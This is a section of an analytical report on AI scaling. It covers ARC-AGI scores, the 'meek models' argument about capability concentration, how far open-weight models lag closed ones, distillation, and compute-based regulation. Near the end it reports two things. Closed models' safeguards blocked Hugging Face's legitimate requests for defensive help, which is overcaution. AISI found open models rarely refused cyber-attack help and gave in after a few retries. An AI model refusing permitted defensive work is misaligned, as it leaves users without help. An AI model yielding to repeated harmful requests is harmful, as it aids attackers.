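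The table brings together scores that several groups published between 2025 and the end of 2026. The small networks learned from puzzles alone.

| System | Kind | Date | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Large | 2025 | 37.0% | 4.9% |
| Grok 4 | Large | 2025 | 66.7% | 16.0% |
| HRM | Small | June 2025 | 40.3% | 5.0% |
| TRM | Small | October 2025 | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Large | December 2025 | | 37.6% |
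| Universal Reasoning Model | Small | December 2025 | 53.8% | 16.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, best single agent | Large | 2026 | | 74% |
| Simpler TRM | Small | November 2026 | 50.0% | 8.3% |
| Model with 76 million parameters | Small | December 2026 | | 35.7% |

The TRM beat Gemini 2.5 Pro but was behind Grok 4 from the start. Large models then improved much faster on ARC-AGI-2. The difference in test sets also tends to favour the small networks, because the HRM and TRM scores come from public puzzles, and the HRM did worse on hidden ones.

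Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026), in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, provide the cleanest comparison among small networks, using the same data, parameters and compute as the TRM. Their version replaces the TRM's separate y and z with a single state, parts of which change quickly and parts slowly, and reads the answer only from the slow parts. This raised the best Sudoku score from 88.3% to 92.1%. Running the finished network for 64 rounds instead of 16 raised its final score from 91.2% to 96.7%, so small recursive networks also benefit from more inference compute. They did not train a language model with the same budget, but one would probably do badly with so few operations.

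The annual ARC Prize contest limits how much compute an entry can use. In 2025, the winning entry scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2 at a cost of $0.20 a puzzle, while ARC Prize measured Opus 4.5 at 37.6% and $2.20 a puzzle. A year later, the winning entry scored 91.25%. The winner, an Austrian group called the Fields Model Initiative, announced in *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* that its system used open-source AI and ran without internet access. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that three other teams passed 85% and attributes the year's progress to symbolic reasoning and to systems that adapt during the test.

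This is the best evidence in the section that ingenuity can replace compute when a model is run. It is weaker evidence about training, because a contest system that starts from a released language model relies on the compute someone else used to pretrain it.

### What a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 shows

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces puzzles with small games that come without instructions. A player has to explore, discover the rules and the goal, and then plan. People can solve all of the games. Scores depend on how many actions a player needs, so trying actions at random scores badly.

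Scores also depend heavily on the software around the model. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* distinguishes a standard setup, in which a model carries forward only the notes it writes, from an adapted one, which preserves its earlier reasoning and condenses long histories. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in July 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% in the official setup, which discarded its reasoning after every action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how much the model gained from keeping that reasoning.

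| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in the adapted setup, which keeps the model's earlier reasoning, Astra scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every level of reasoning effort, including none. In the standard setup, it scored between 17.5% and 62.7%. Keeping earlier reasoning therefore mattered much more than doing more of it. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports the objection that rival developers could not use the adapted setup that produced Astra's score. Gemini 4 Argon's later result weakens this objection, because Google's model gained even more from its own adapted setup.

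These scores refute the idea that large language models would struggle for long on a test of unfamiliar problems. They also refute ARC Prize's more specific prediction that AI would keep needing more actions than people, even when it could finish a game. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels.

They don't show that scale alone was responsible, because OpenAI also changed its pretraining and RL, and possibly the architecture. If GPT-6 Astra is looped, as Latent Space reported, the largest models already use a form of the repetition that makes tiny networks effective.

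Sutskever's complaint is still partly valid. The benchmark counts the actions a model takes in a new game but not the enormous training that came before, so a model can use few actions and still have been trained very inefficiently. The games are also short, with fixed rules and definite goals. ARC Prize states that a perfect score is not proof of AGI, and it plans a successor for early 2027 that will test invention.

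Astra also wrote compact notes, in a notation it had made up, on where objects were, how they interacted and which moves to make. When ARC Prize allowed it to run code, it wrote a maze solver for one game, added a program for moving guards, and checked its predictions against what happened. In effect, a language model had built a symbolic world model. This supports LeCun and Marcus's view that such models are valuable, but it counts against the view that developers must design them into the architecture.

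A much smaller system achieved something similar with help from its designers. The leading contest entry in June, from Tufa Labs, was a small open language model that played by writing and running Python, according to ARC Prize. Tufa Labs later won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.6%, slightly above GPT-6.2 Astra's score in the standard setup. The conditions were different and the entry was built for this one test, so the scores don't show that the two are equally capable.

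### Altman's bet and the crowded field

Sam Altman, one of the people who have profited most from the present recipe, expects it to change. In March 2026 he said he would bet that there was "another new architecture to find", with as large a gain as transformers had brought over LSTMs. In *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, Marcus presents Altman as retreating after ridiculing the same opinion in 2022.

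Altman moved closer to Marcus's position, but his comparison with transformers supports only part of it. Transformers increased the returns to compute, and companies responded by building much larger models. Another gain of that kind would probably lead them to buy more chips. Altman also predicted a discovery without claiming to have made one. Marcus cites problems at xAI and a delayed model at Meta as further signs that insiders are losing faith, though either company could simply have made mistakes.

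A new architecture may be slow to appear if few people look for it. Sutskever said scaling "sucked out all the air in the room" and left more companies than ideas. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (Lu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) examined 7.2 million computer science papers from 1990 to 2025 to see whether successful methods draw attention away from alternatives.

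They took the ten most distinctive keywords from each abstract and measured how unevenly each year's papers were spread across that year's keywords. Their measure, the Gini coefficient, is 0 when every keyword gets the same attention and approaches 1 when a single keyword gets all of it. It barely moved until 2017, when the transformer appeared, and then rose from 0.26 to 0.33 by 2025. Over the same period, AI's share of the papers grew from 40% to over 55%. Researchers switched fields roughly 919,000 times, and 54% of those moves were into AI.

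Lu and colleagues also treated each established noun as an idea and tracked when it came into and fell out of use. After each breakthrough, the number of active ideas rose, then dropped below the level their fitted curve predicted, and the drop was steeper after the transformer than after AlexNet. They conclude that a dominant method can use up the variety of ideas its successor would come from.

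The narrowing looks real, but its cause is less certain. Popular AI (2026), in *Study of 7.2 million papers*, points out that nouns are an imperfect measure of ideas, since researchers can describe a new method in old words. Investment and computing power also grew quickly after 2017, so the transformer may not be the cause. Much industrial research never appears in papers. The count of moves into AI is also a weak measure of moves toward the present recipe, because it includes people who take up world models or neurosymbolic systems.

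If Lu and colleagues are right, the lack of a proven replacement is weaker evidence that none exists. It could mean that few people have tried, or that those who tried lacked the compute to reach the scale at which their methods would overtake the present recipe. Interest in alternatives has grown at least at the ARC Prize contest, which rewards new ideas and publishes the winning methods. It received 47 papers in 2024, 90 in 2025 and 708 in 2026.

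## Whether capability concentrates in a few very large models

Training a frontier model costs hundreds of millions of dollars or more, which could leave a few rich companies with most of the capability. Diminishing returns work against this, because the biggest spender pays more and more for a smaller advantage. Gundlach and colleagues develop this argument in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, where "meek" describes models trained or run on a limited budget. The argument relies only on diminishing returns, so it doesn't require scaling to reach a ceiling or run short of any input.

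### A fixed budget against a growing one

Gundlach's group compare two developers who each spend $1,000 on a training run in year zero, enough for about 10²⁰ operations. One goes on spending $1,000. The other multiplies its spending by 3.57 each year, which is the historical fivefold growth in training compute divided by the 1.4-fold yearly improvement in what a dollar of hardware can do. Both developers get the better hardware. Both also get better algorithms, which make the same compute go 2.8 times as far each year. Effective compute therefore grows 3.92-fold a year on the fixed budget and 14-fold on the growing one. After t years, the gap between their losses is

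gap = E₀·(3.92^(−αt) − 14^(−αt))

E₀ is the excess loss both start with, about 0.85 nats per token, and α is the exponent of 0.155.

| Year | Larger developer's spending on a run | Excess loss, fixed budget | Excess loss, growing budget | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | $3,570 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.12 | 1.2 |
| 3.3 | $70,000 | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 1.9 |
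| 5 | $580,000 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 2.7 |
| 10 | $336 million | 0.10 | 0.014 | 0.09 | 7.2 |
| 20 | $113 trillion | 0.012 | 0.0002 | 0.012 | 52 |

The gap widens at first because the larger developer moves down the curve faster. It then closes because both approach the same floor. The turning point comes at

t = ln(ln 14/ln 3.92)/(α·ln 3.57)

which is 3.3 years. Murray, in *The rise of smaller ‘meek models’ could democratize AI systems*, gives roughly five years, but the gap changes so little around its peak that the difference hardly matters. The exponent matters much more. With the value of 0.057 from Kaplan's group, the turning point comes after 9.1 years.

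Other assumptions have less effect. The peak would come after 3.5 years if compute spending grew threefold a year, as Epoch AI estimates it does at OpenAI, and after 3.3 years if it grew fourfold, as Epoch AI estimates for Anthropic. If algorithms improved tenfold a year, the peak would come after 2.0 years. The $113 trillion in the last row of the table is impossible, since the whole world produces about that much in a year, but Gundlach's group found that halting the growth in investment after five years hardly changed the gap.

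The formula for the turning point doesn't include the starting budget, so the gap peaks the same length of time after a developer stops raising its spending, whatever its budget was. A company that had stayed at Grok 4's budget since July 2025 would be furthest behind in late 2028. Its deficit would be much smaller than in the table, because the gap always peaks at 24% of the starting excess loss, and under this law that loss is only about 0.078 at Grok 4's scale. The company would therefore never be more than 0.019 behind.

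### When a small gap in loss still matters

To interpret these gaps, Gundlach's group ask how much text an ideal observer would need to tell which of two models predicts it better, with a 5% chance of error. The expected number of tokens is about 2.65 divided by the gap, which gives 13 tokens at the peak, 30 after ten years and about 220 after twenty. They take the rising number as a sign that the models are becoming indistinguishable. But 220 tokens is only a paragraph or two, so a perfect judge could still pick the better model from a short passage after two decades of convergence. People are much worse judges, so the paper adds a factor that slows the observer down.

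The ratio in the table's last column keeps growing, unlike the gap in loss. If the error rate on each step of a long task fell in proportion to excess loss, the larger developer's model could finish tasks about seven times as long as the smaller developer's could after ten years, and 52 times as long after twenty, when the gap in loss has almost disappeared.

In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Gundlach and others at MIT call a measure of performance meek if the gap between two developers eventually vanishes even though one's compute keeps growing exponentially faster, and mighty if some gap remains. Any measure with a maximum is meek, because both developers end up near the maximum. A measure without a maximum is meek only if it grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, and very few useful measures grow that slowly. Capability on the scale behind the Epoch Capabilities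 Index (ECI), for example, grows faster than that. It rises with the logarithm of compute, so the larger developer's lead on that scale would keep growing by the same amount every year.

The same ability can produce both kinds of measure. A software engineer who checks an AI agent's code every few hours wants as few mistakes as possible in each stretch. Since the number of mistakes can't fall below zero, this engineer will notice less and less difference between cheap and expensive models. Another engineer, who wants to hand over the longest task that an agent can finish with acceptable reliability, will keep finding the expensive model better. In chess, a cheap phone can now beat the world champion, so a larger computer is useful for beating other chess programs but not for beating people.

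Gundlach's group also list exceptions to their argument, which assumes that every model is learning to predict the same fixed body of human text. RL and text written by models change what a model learns, so two developers may no longer be approaching the same loss floor. A tiny difference in average loss can also hide a large difference in ability, as Gwern argued in 2020. In competitive settings, a slight advantage may decide who wins, and an opponent can look for situations that the weaker model has never encountered. These exceptions cover much of what frontier developers now spend their compute on, so the convergence result is better supported for pretraining than for the models that companies sell.

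### Running a large model on a small budget

Most people never train a model and only need to run one. The inference version of the argument is about how good a model a user can run on a fixed budget of one cent per million tokens. Gundlach's group assume that the size of model a user can afford grows ninefold a year. Under Hoffmann's rule, a model nine times as large is trained with 81 times the compute. With a further 2.8-fold gain from algorithms, the effective training compute of the affordable model grows about 227-fold a year, against 14-fold for the best model. A user who starts with a model a thousand times behind in effective training compute would catch up in two and a half years and run the best model available from then on.

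This is probably too optimistic. The ninefold figure comes from falling prices, which partly reflect competition, and Gundlach's group concedes that the calculation counts some algorithmic gains twice. The paper's evidence is also mixed. The gap to the best score on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic subjects, narrowed quickly for models that cost between 50 cents and a dollar per million tokens. But when the group sorted models by number of parameters instead, the gap for small models stayed the same or widened. The inference version also requires someone to train the large model and let others use it. It therefore supports the idea that many people will be able to use advanced AI, but not the idea that many companies will be able to make it.

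### Reasons the leaders could stay ahead

The training version assumes that everyone gets the same algorithms at the same time. If the larger developer instead keeps all its improvements secret, and the smaller one gains only from better hardware, the gap peaks at 0.55 after 5.8 years, almost three times as high as before, and is still 0.49 after ten years. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* accepts that secrecy could slow convergence a great deal. Cheap models still catch up on bounded measures eventually if any progress spreads at all, as the paper points out, but that could take a very long time.

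Public algorithms can also favour large developers. In experiments with LSTMs and transformers, Gundlach and colleagues found that the most important improvements save more compute at larger scale. Adding this to the model has the same effect as making the larger developer's spending grow faster. If the yearly growth factor of that spending doubled to 7.1, the gap would peak slightly earlier, after 2.9 years, but the peak would be about a third larger.

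A company pays for a training run once, however many customers it has. A $1 billion run adds $10 to the cost of every million tokens if the company sells 100 trillion of them, but only 10 cents if it sells 100 times as many. A newcomer with few customers therefore has to charge more or lose money. As training runs get more expensive relative to total sales, the market can support fewer companies at the frontier. This holds even if the best model is only slightly better than its rivals, as long as customers prefer the best model when prices are similar.

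The argument weakens if someone pays for training for another reason, as several companies do. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, which reports an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, lists some of them. Nvidia's open models help it sell chips, and Alibaba uses its models to bring customers to its cloud business. China's government supports several developers, partly through a state fund of about $8 billion. But such support can end. Meta released its Llama models openly for years but kept the weights of its newer Muse Spark to itself, and companies now tend to wait longer between announcing a model and publishing its weights.

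*My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026) suggests that closed laboratories may pull ahead by applying reinforcement learning directly to feedback from their users. A company that publishes its weights doesn't see what most users do with them. The advantage would come from having many customers, so a rival could not get it just by buying more chips.

### How far open-weight models trail

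Open-weight models, which anyone can download, show how fast capability spreads. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, they trailed the best closed models by about three months on average in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. In Epoch AI's data, the May gap was 8 points on the ECI, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. At the long-run pace of 14 points a year, 8 points of progress would take almost seven months. So when the frontier is moving fast, a large gap in capability can look small when measured in months.

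The lag also depends on when it is measured. It is shortest when an open model is released and grows every day until the next one appears. Sebastian Raschka compares the release date of each open model's weights with the date a closed model first reached the same score. According to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, these lags are mostly between two and six months. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind at its release. On 3 December 2026 it was still the best open model, with a score of 337 against 368 for Claude Fable 5.2. A closed model had first reached Kimi's score about 93 days earlier.

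Open models tend to lag further on harder tests. *How far behind are open models?* compares models on 17 benchmarks and puts the lag at four to six months on public tests, but eight to ten months on tests whose questions are secret. Developers may be preparing their models for the public tests. In cybersecurity, Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the best open model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind.

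The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested that model's predecessor, GLM-5.2, more closely. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier on 70 short tasks. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. That fits the idea that differences in reliability matter more on long tasks, though AISI used few such simulations and could not tell whether models stalled because they lacked hacking skill or because they planned poorly. The overall lag of four to seven months was shorter than the six to ten months AISI had measured through most of 2025. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 probably the strongest open model in cybersecurity at its release, but significantly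 less capable than the strongest closed American models.

The trend over several years is unclear. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser and an advocate for open models, found that closed models led open ones by 8 percentage points in January 2024 and by almost nothing in February 2025, after the release of DeepSeek's R1. By mid-2026 the lead had risen to 3.3 points, as Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* reports. Mozilla also calculated that the length of task open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 for closed ones. If those rates continued, open models, which Mozilla estimates are 4.4 months behind, would overtake closed ones in under a year. That seems unlikely, and the faster doubling may only reflect how far behind open models once were.

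None of these figures tests the Meek Models calculation directly, because the leading open-weight developers don't have fixed budgets. With a fixed budget, a developer takes 1.9 times as long as the leader to reach any given loss. It would match the leader's year-two result in year four and the leader's year-five result in year ten, so its lag would keep growing even as the gap in loss closed. A steady lag of a few months means open developers are raising their spending, learning from the leaders, or both.

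### Ordinary hardware and falling prices

Most people who have a copy of a very large open model can't run it, according to Mozilla. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes and that Mozilla suggests running it on at least 64 AI chips. On the index Mozilla used, the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the best model overall, and the best that fits on one chip scored 23 points below. Open models' lag of about four months applies only to people who rent large ones from a company that runs them.

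Smaller models catch up in time. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that can run on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less on several measures. This comparison comes closest to the inference version of the argument, except that it fixes the machine instead of the budget. The measures include tests of academic knowledge, on which any model's score must eventually level off. The lag might well be longer on long agentic tasks.

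The price of a given level of ability has fallen quickly for people who rent their models. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) measured the lowest cost of reaching particular scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, and found that it had fallen by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year, since 2023. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's o3, which in January 2025 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

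The price of reaching a given score falls more slowly as the score gets older. Yeniçağ's *Yapay zekada benzeri görülmemiş ucuzlama rallisi* reports that the price falls by 66% a quarter at first and by 32% a quarter after two years. Those rates equal about a 75-fold drop a year and a less than fivefold drop a year, so the 13-fold average describes neither period well.

Capability can become cheap even if only a few companies supply it. Both models in that example are OpenAI's, and Tabarrok (2026) argues in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* that open models threaten the leading companies less than they seem to, because those companies also keep making each level of performance cheaper. Use and revenue can also be distributed very differently. On OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to hundreds of models, eight of the ten most used models in August 2026, measured in tokens, were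 open-weight. But closed providers took 96% of the revenue from models there between May and September 2025. The revenue figure is older, so their current share may be lower.

Interconnects attributes the pattern to closed models continually making more valuable tasks possible, which leaves open models in "perpetual catch-up". Once an open model can do a task, the price of that task falls sharply, and the leading companies earn their money from tasks that only their models can do. They can therefore keep a four-month lead indefinitely, even though rivals match each individual model.

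### Learning from a larger model

Distillation is one reason followers stay close. Developers with full access to a larger "teacher" model can train a smaller "student" model to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. If the teacher assigns 60% to "doctor", 30% to "nurse" and 10% to "surgeon", the student learns from all three numbers in a single example, while ordinary text contains only the word somebody wrote.

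A company that can only buy answers from a rival's model doesn't see those probabilities, but it can collect the solutions and train on them. This saves a great deal of RL compute, because a model learns little from RL on problems it almost never solves but can immediately imitate a teacher's correct solution. The student can then continue with its own RL.

Distillation reduces the gap but also makes followers dependent on the leader. A student model learns mainly what its teacher can already do, so followers who rely on distillation can't go far beyond the frontier without their own research and compute. If a leading company kept its best model for internal use, rivals couldn't train on its answers. Distillation can also discourage the investment it depends on, because a company has less reason to pay for a huge training run if competitors can copy much of the result within months.

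Nobody outside the companies knows how much of the narrow gap comes from distillation. @IT reports that in late July 2026, less than a week after Moonshot released Kimi K3, the White House stepped up its accusations of improper distillation by Chinese companies and hinted at sanctions and a ban on American companies using Chinese models. Developers who object to distillation usually accuse a rival of breaking their terms of service, because it is unclear whether copyright covers a model's weights. Followers also have other ways to improve. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai said that every gain from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 came from further training of the same base model. That doesn't settle where the material for that training came from.

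### How a new method would change the lead

If scaling with current methods keeps giving smaller returns and nothing replaces it, conditions would most closely match those in the Meek Models argument. Cheap models would approach the best ones on any task with a maximum score. The largest developers would keep an advantage in very long tasks and in direct competition, where small differences in reliability add up.

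A successor that needs enormous scale would favour the largest developers much more. If a new method does better only with 10,000 times the effective compute that two developers start with, then at the growth rates above the larger developer reaches that level in 3.5 years and the one with a fixed budget in 6.7. The larger developer would have the method to itself for a little over three years. This assumes that better algorithms reduce the amount of arithmetic both developers need. If the method needs a fixed amount of arithmetic, only hardware and spending count, and the two would need 5.7 and 27 years. The developer with the fixed budget would then have to wait more than two decades to use the method, even if it knew every detail of how it worked.

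A successor that needs little compute would reduce the advantage of size, but not necessarily remove it. If everyone got a method that made compute 100 times as effective, every model's excess loss would fall by about half, and so would the gaps between models. Large companies could also apply the method with much more compute, as they did with the transformer. The result would depend mainly on who knew the method. A small company that kept it secret might lead for a while, which is roughly what Sutskever's company hopes to do. Capability would then be concentrated in a company that wasn't one of the largest.

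### Rules based on training compute

Several governments use training compute to decide which models need extra scrutiny. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risks, and American rules have used a threshold of 10²⁶. Regulators can estimate a model's compute before it is finished, but they can't estimate its abilities that early. However, compute is a poor way to compare the abilities of models from different years, as Epoch AI's figures show.

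| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148 |

The European threshold covers GPT-4 but not Kimi K2.5, which scores 22 points higher with just over a quarter of the compute. Kimi K2.5 also roughly matches Grok 4 with about 1/86 of its compute, though Epoch AI calls its Grok 4 estimate speculative. The usual rate of algorithmic progress can't alone explain such a large reduction in half a year. Grok 4 may have used its compute inefficiently, and Kimi K2.5 may have benefited from distillation or preparation for the benchmarks.

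A fixed compute threshold also covers more models over time. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 notable models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations by the start of 2027 and over 200 by 2030, with the 2030 scenarios ranging from 61 to 528. It concludes that regulators would have to handle a large number of models or keep raising the threshold.

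Whether raising the threshold makes sense depends on what the rule is for. A regulator who wants to examine the most advanced models of the day has to raise it as fast as the largest training runs grow, or about 4.6-fold a year in Epoch AI's central projection. A regulator who wants to catch every model with a particular dangerous ability has to lower it as algorithms improve, by a factor of 2.8 a year at the rate Meek Models assumes. If both thresholds started at 10²⁶, they would differ by a factor of about 165 after two years, so a single threshold can't serve both purposes for long.

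Distillation and later training also complicate rules based on training compute. A regulator who counts only a student model's own training run will miss the compute used to train its teacher. GLM-5.3 became more capable than GLM-5.2 without a new pretraining run, so a rule based only on pretraining would have treated the two as the same model.

Gundlach's group suggest that governments may need to regulate data, algorithms and research breakthroughs instead of compute. That would be much harder to enforce, because ideas can spread in conversation and don't need a data centre's power supply. A more practical use of compute thresholds is to decide which models to test first, and then to base the rules for each model on its test results. Smaller models would need another trigger for testing, such as a high score on a public benchmark.

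Limits on chip exports have a similar weakness. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* argues that they can preserve a lasting gap in abilities that have no upper limit, but can only delay a rival in abilities where a fixed level is enough. Many feared misuses are of the second kind. For example, once a model is good enough to help someone run a phishing campaign or reproduce a known software flaw, a better model adds little.

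### The months in which a few firms lead

Gundlach and colleagues call the time before a capability becomes widespread a "governance window". During this window, a government has only a few companies to deal with, and those companies can learn how the models behave and develop safeguards. A company that invested heavily would get a longer window, so a cautious developer has some reason to race ahead. But the head start also lets a small group accumulate power, and nothing in the researchers' model ensures that this group is cautious.

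In cybersecurity, by AISI's figures, defenders with access to the best closed models have four to seven months to find and repair flaws before attackers have something similar without safeguards. That is a short time for a hospital or government department that takes months to update its software. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox repairs into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each.

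Once an open model matches a closed model's ability, companies permanently lose control over who can use that ability. The open model's developer can't monitor users, block accounts or withdraw the model, and users can often remove its training to refuse harmful requests. In AISI's tests, the recent open models rarely refused even with that training in place, and when one did, a few repeated attempts were enough to make it comply. Despite this, the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing models' cyber risks covered only certain closed models in August 2026, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

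Whether a longer window would be better depends on the kind of danger. Every additional developer with frontier capability adds risk if a single badly behaved model could cause a catastrophe, but spreading the capability helps if many well-behaved models can protect people against a few bad ones. Some evidence from cybersecurity supports the second view. When Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, came under attack in 2026, safeguards in the closed models it tried to use blocked its requests for help, so it defended itself with an open model from Z.ai.
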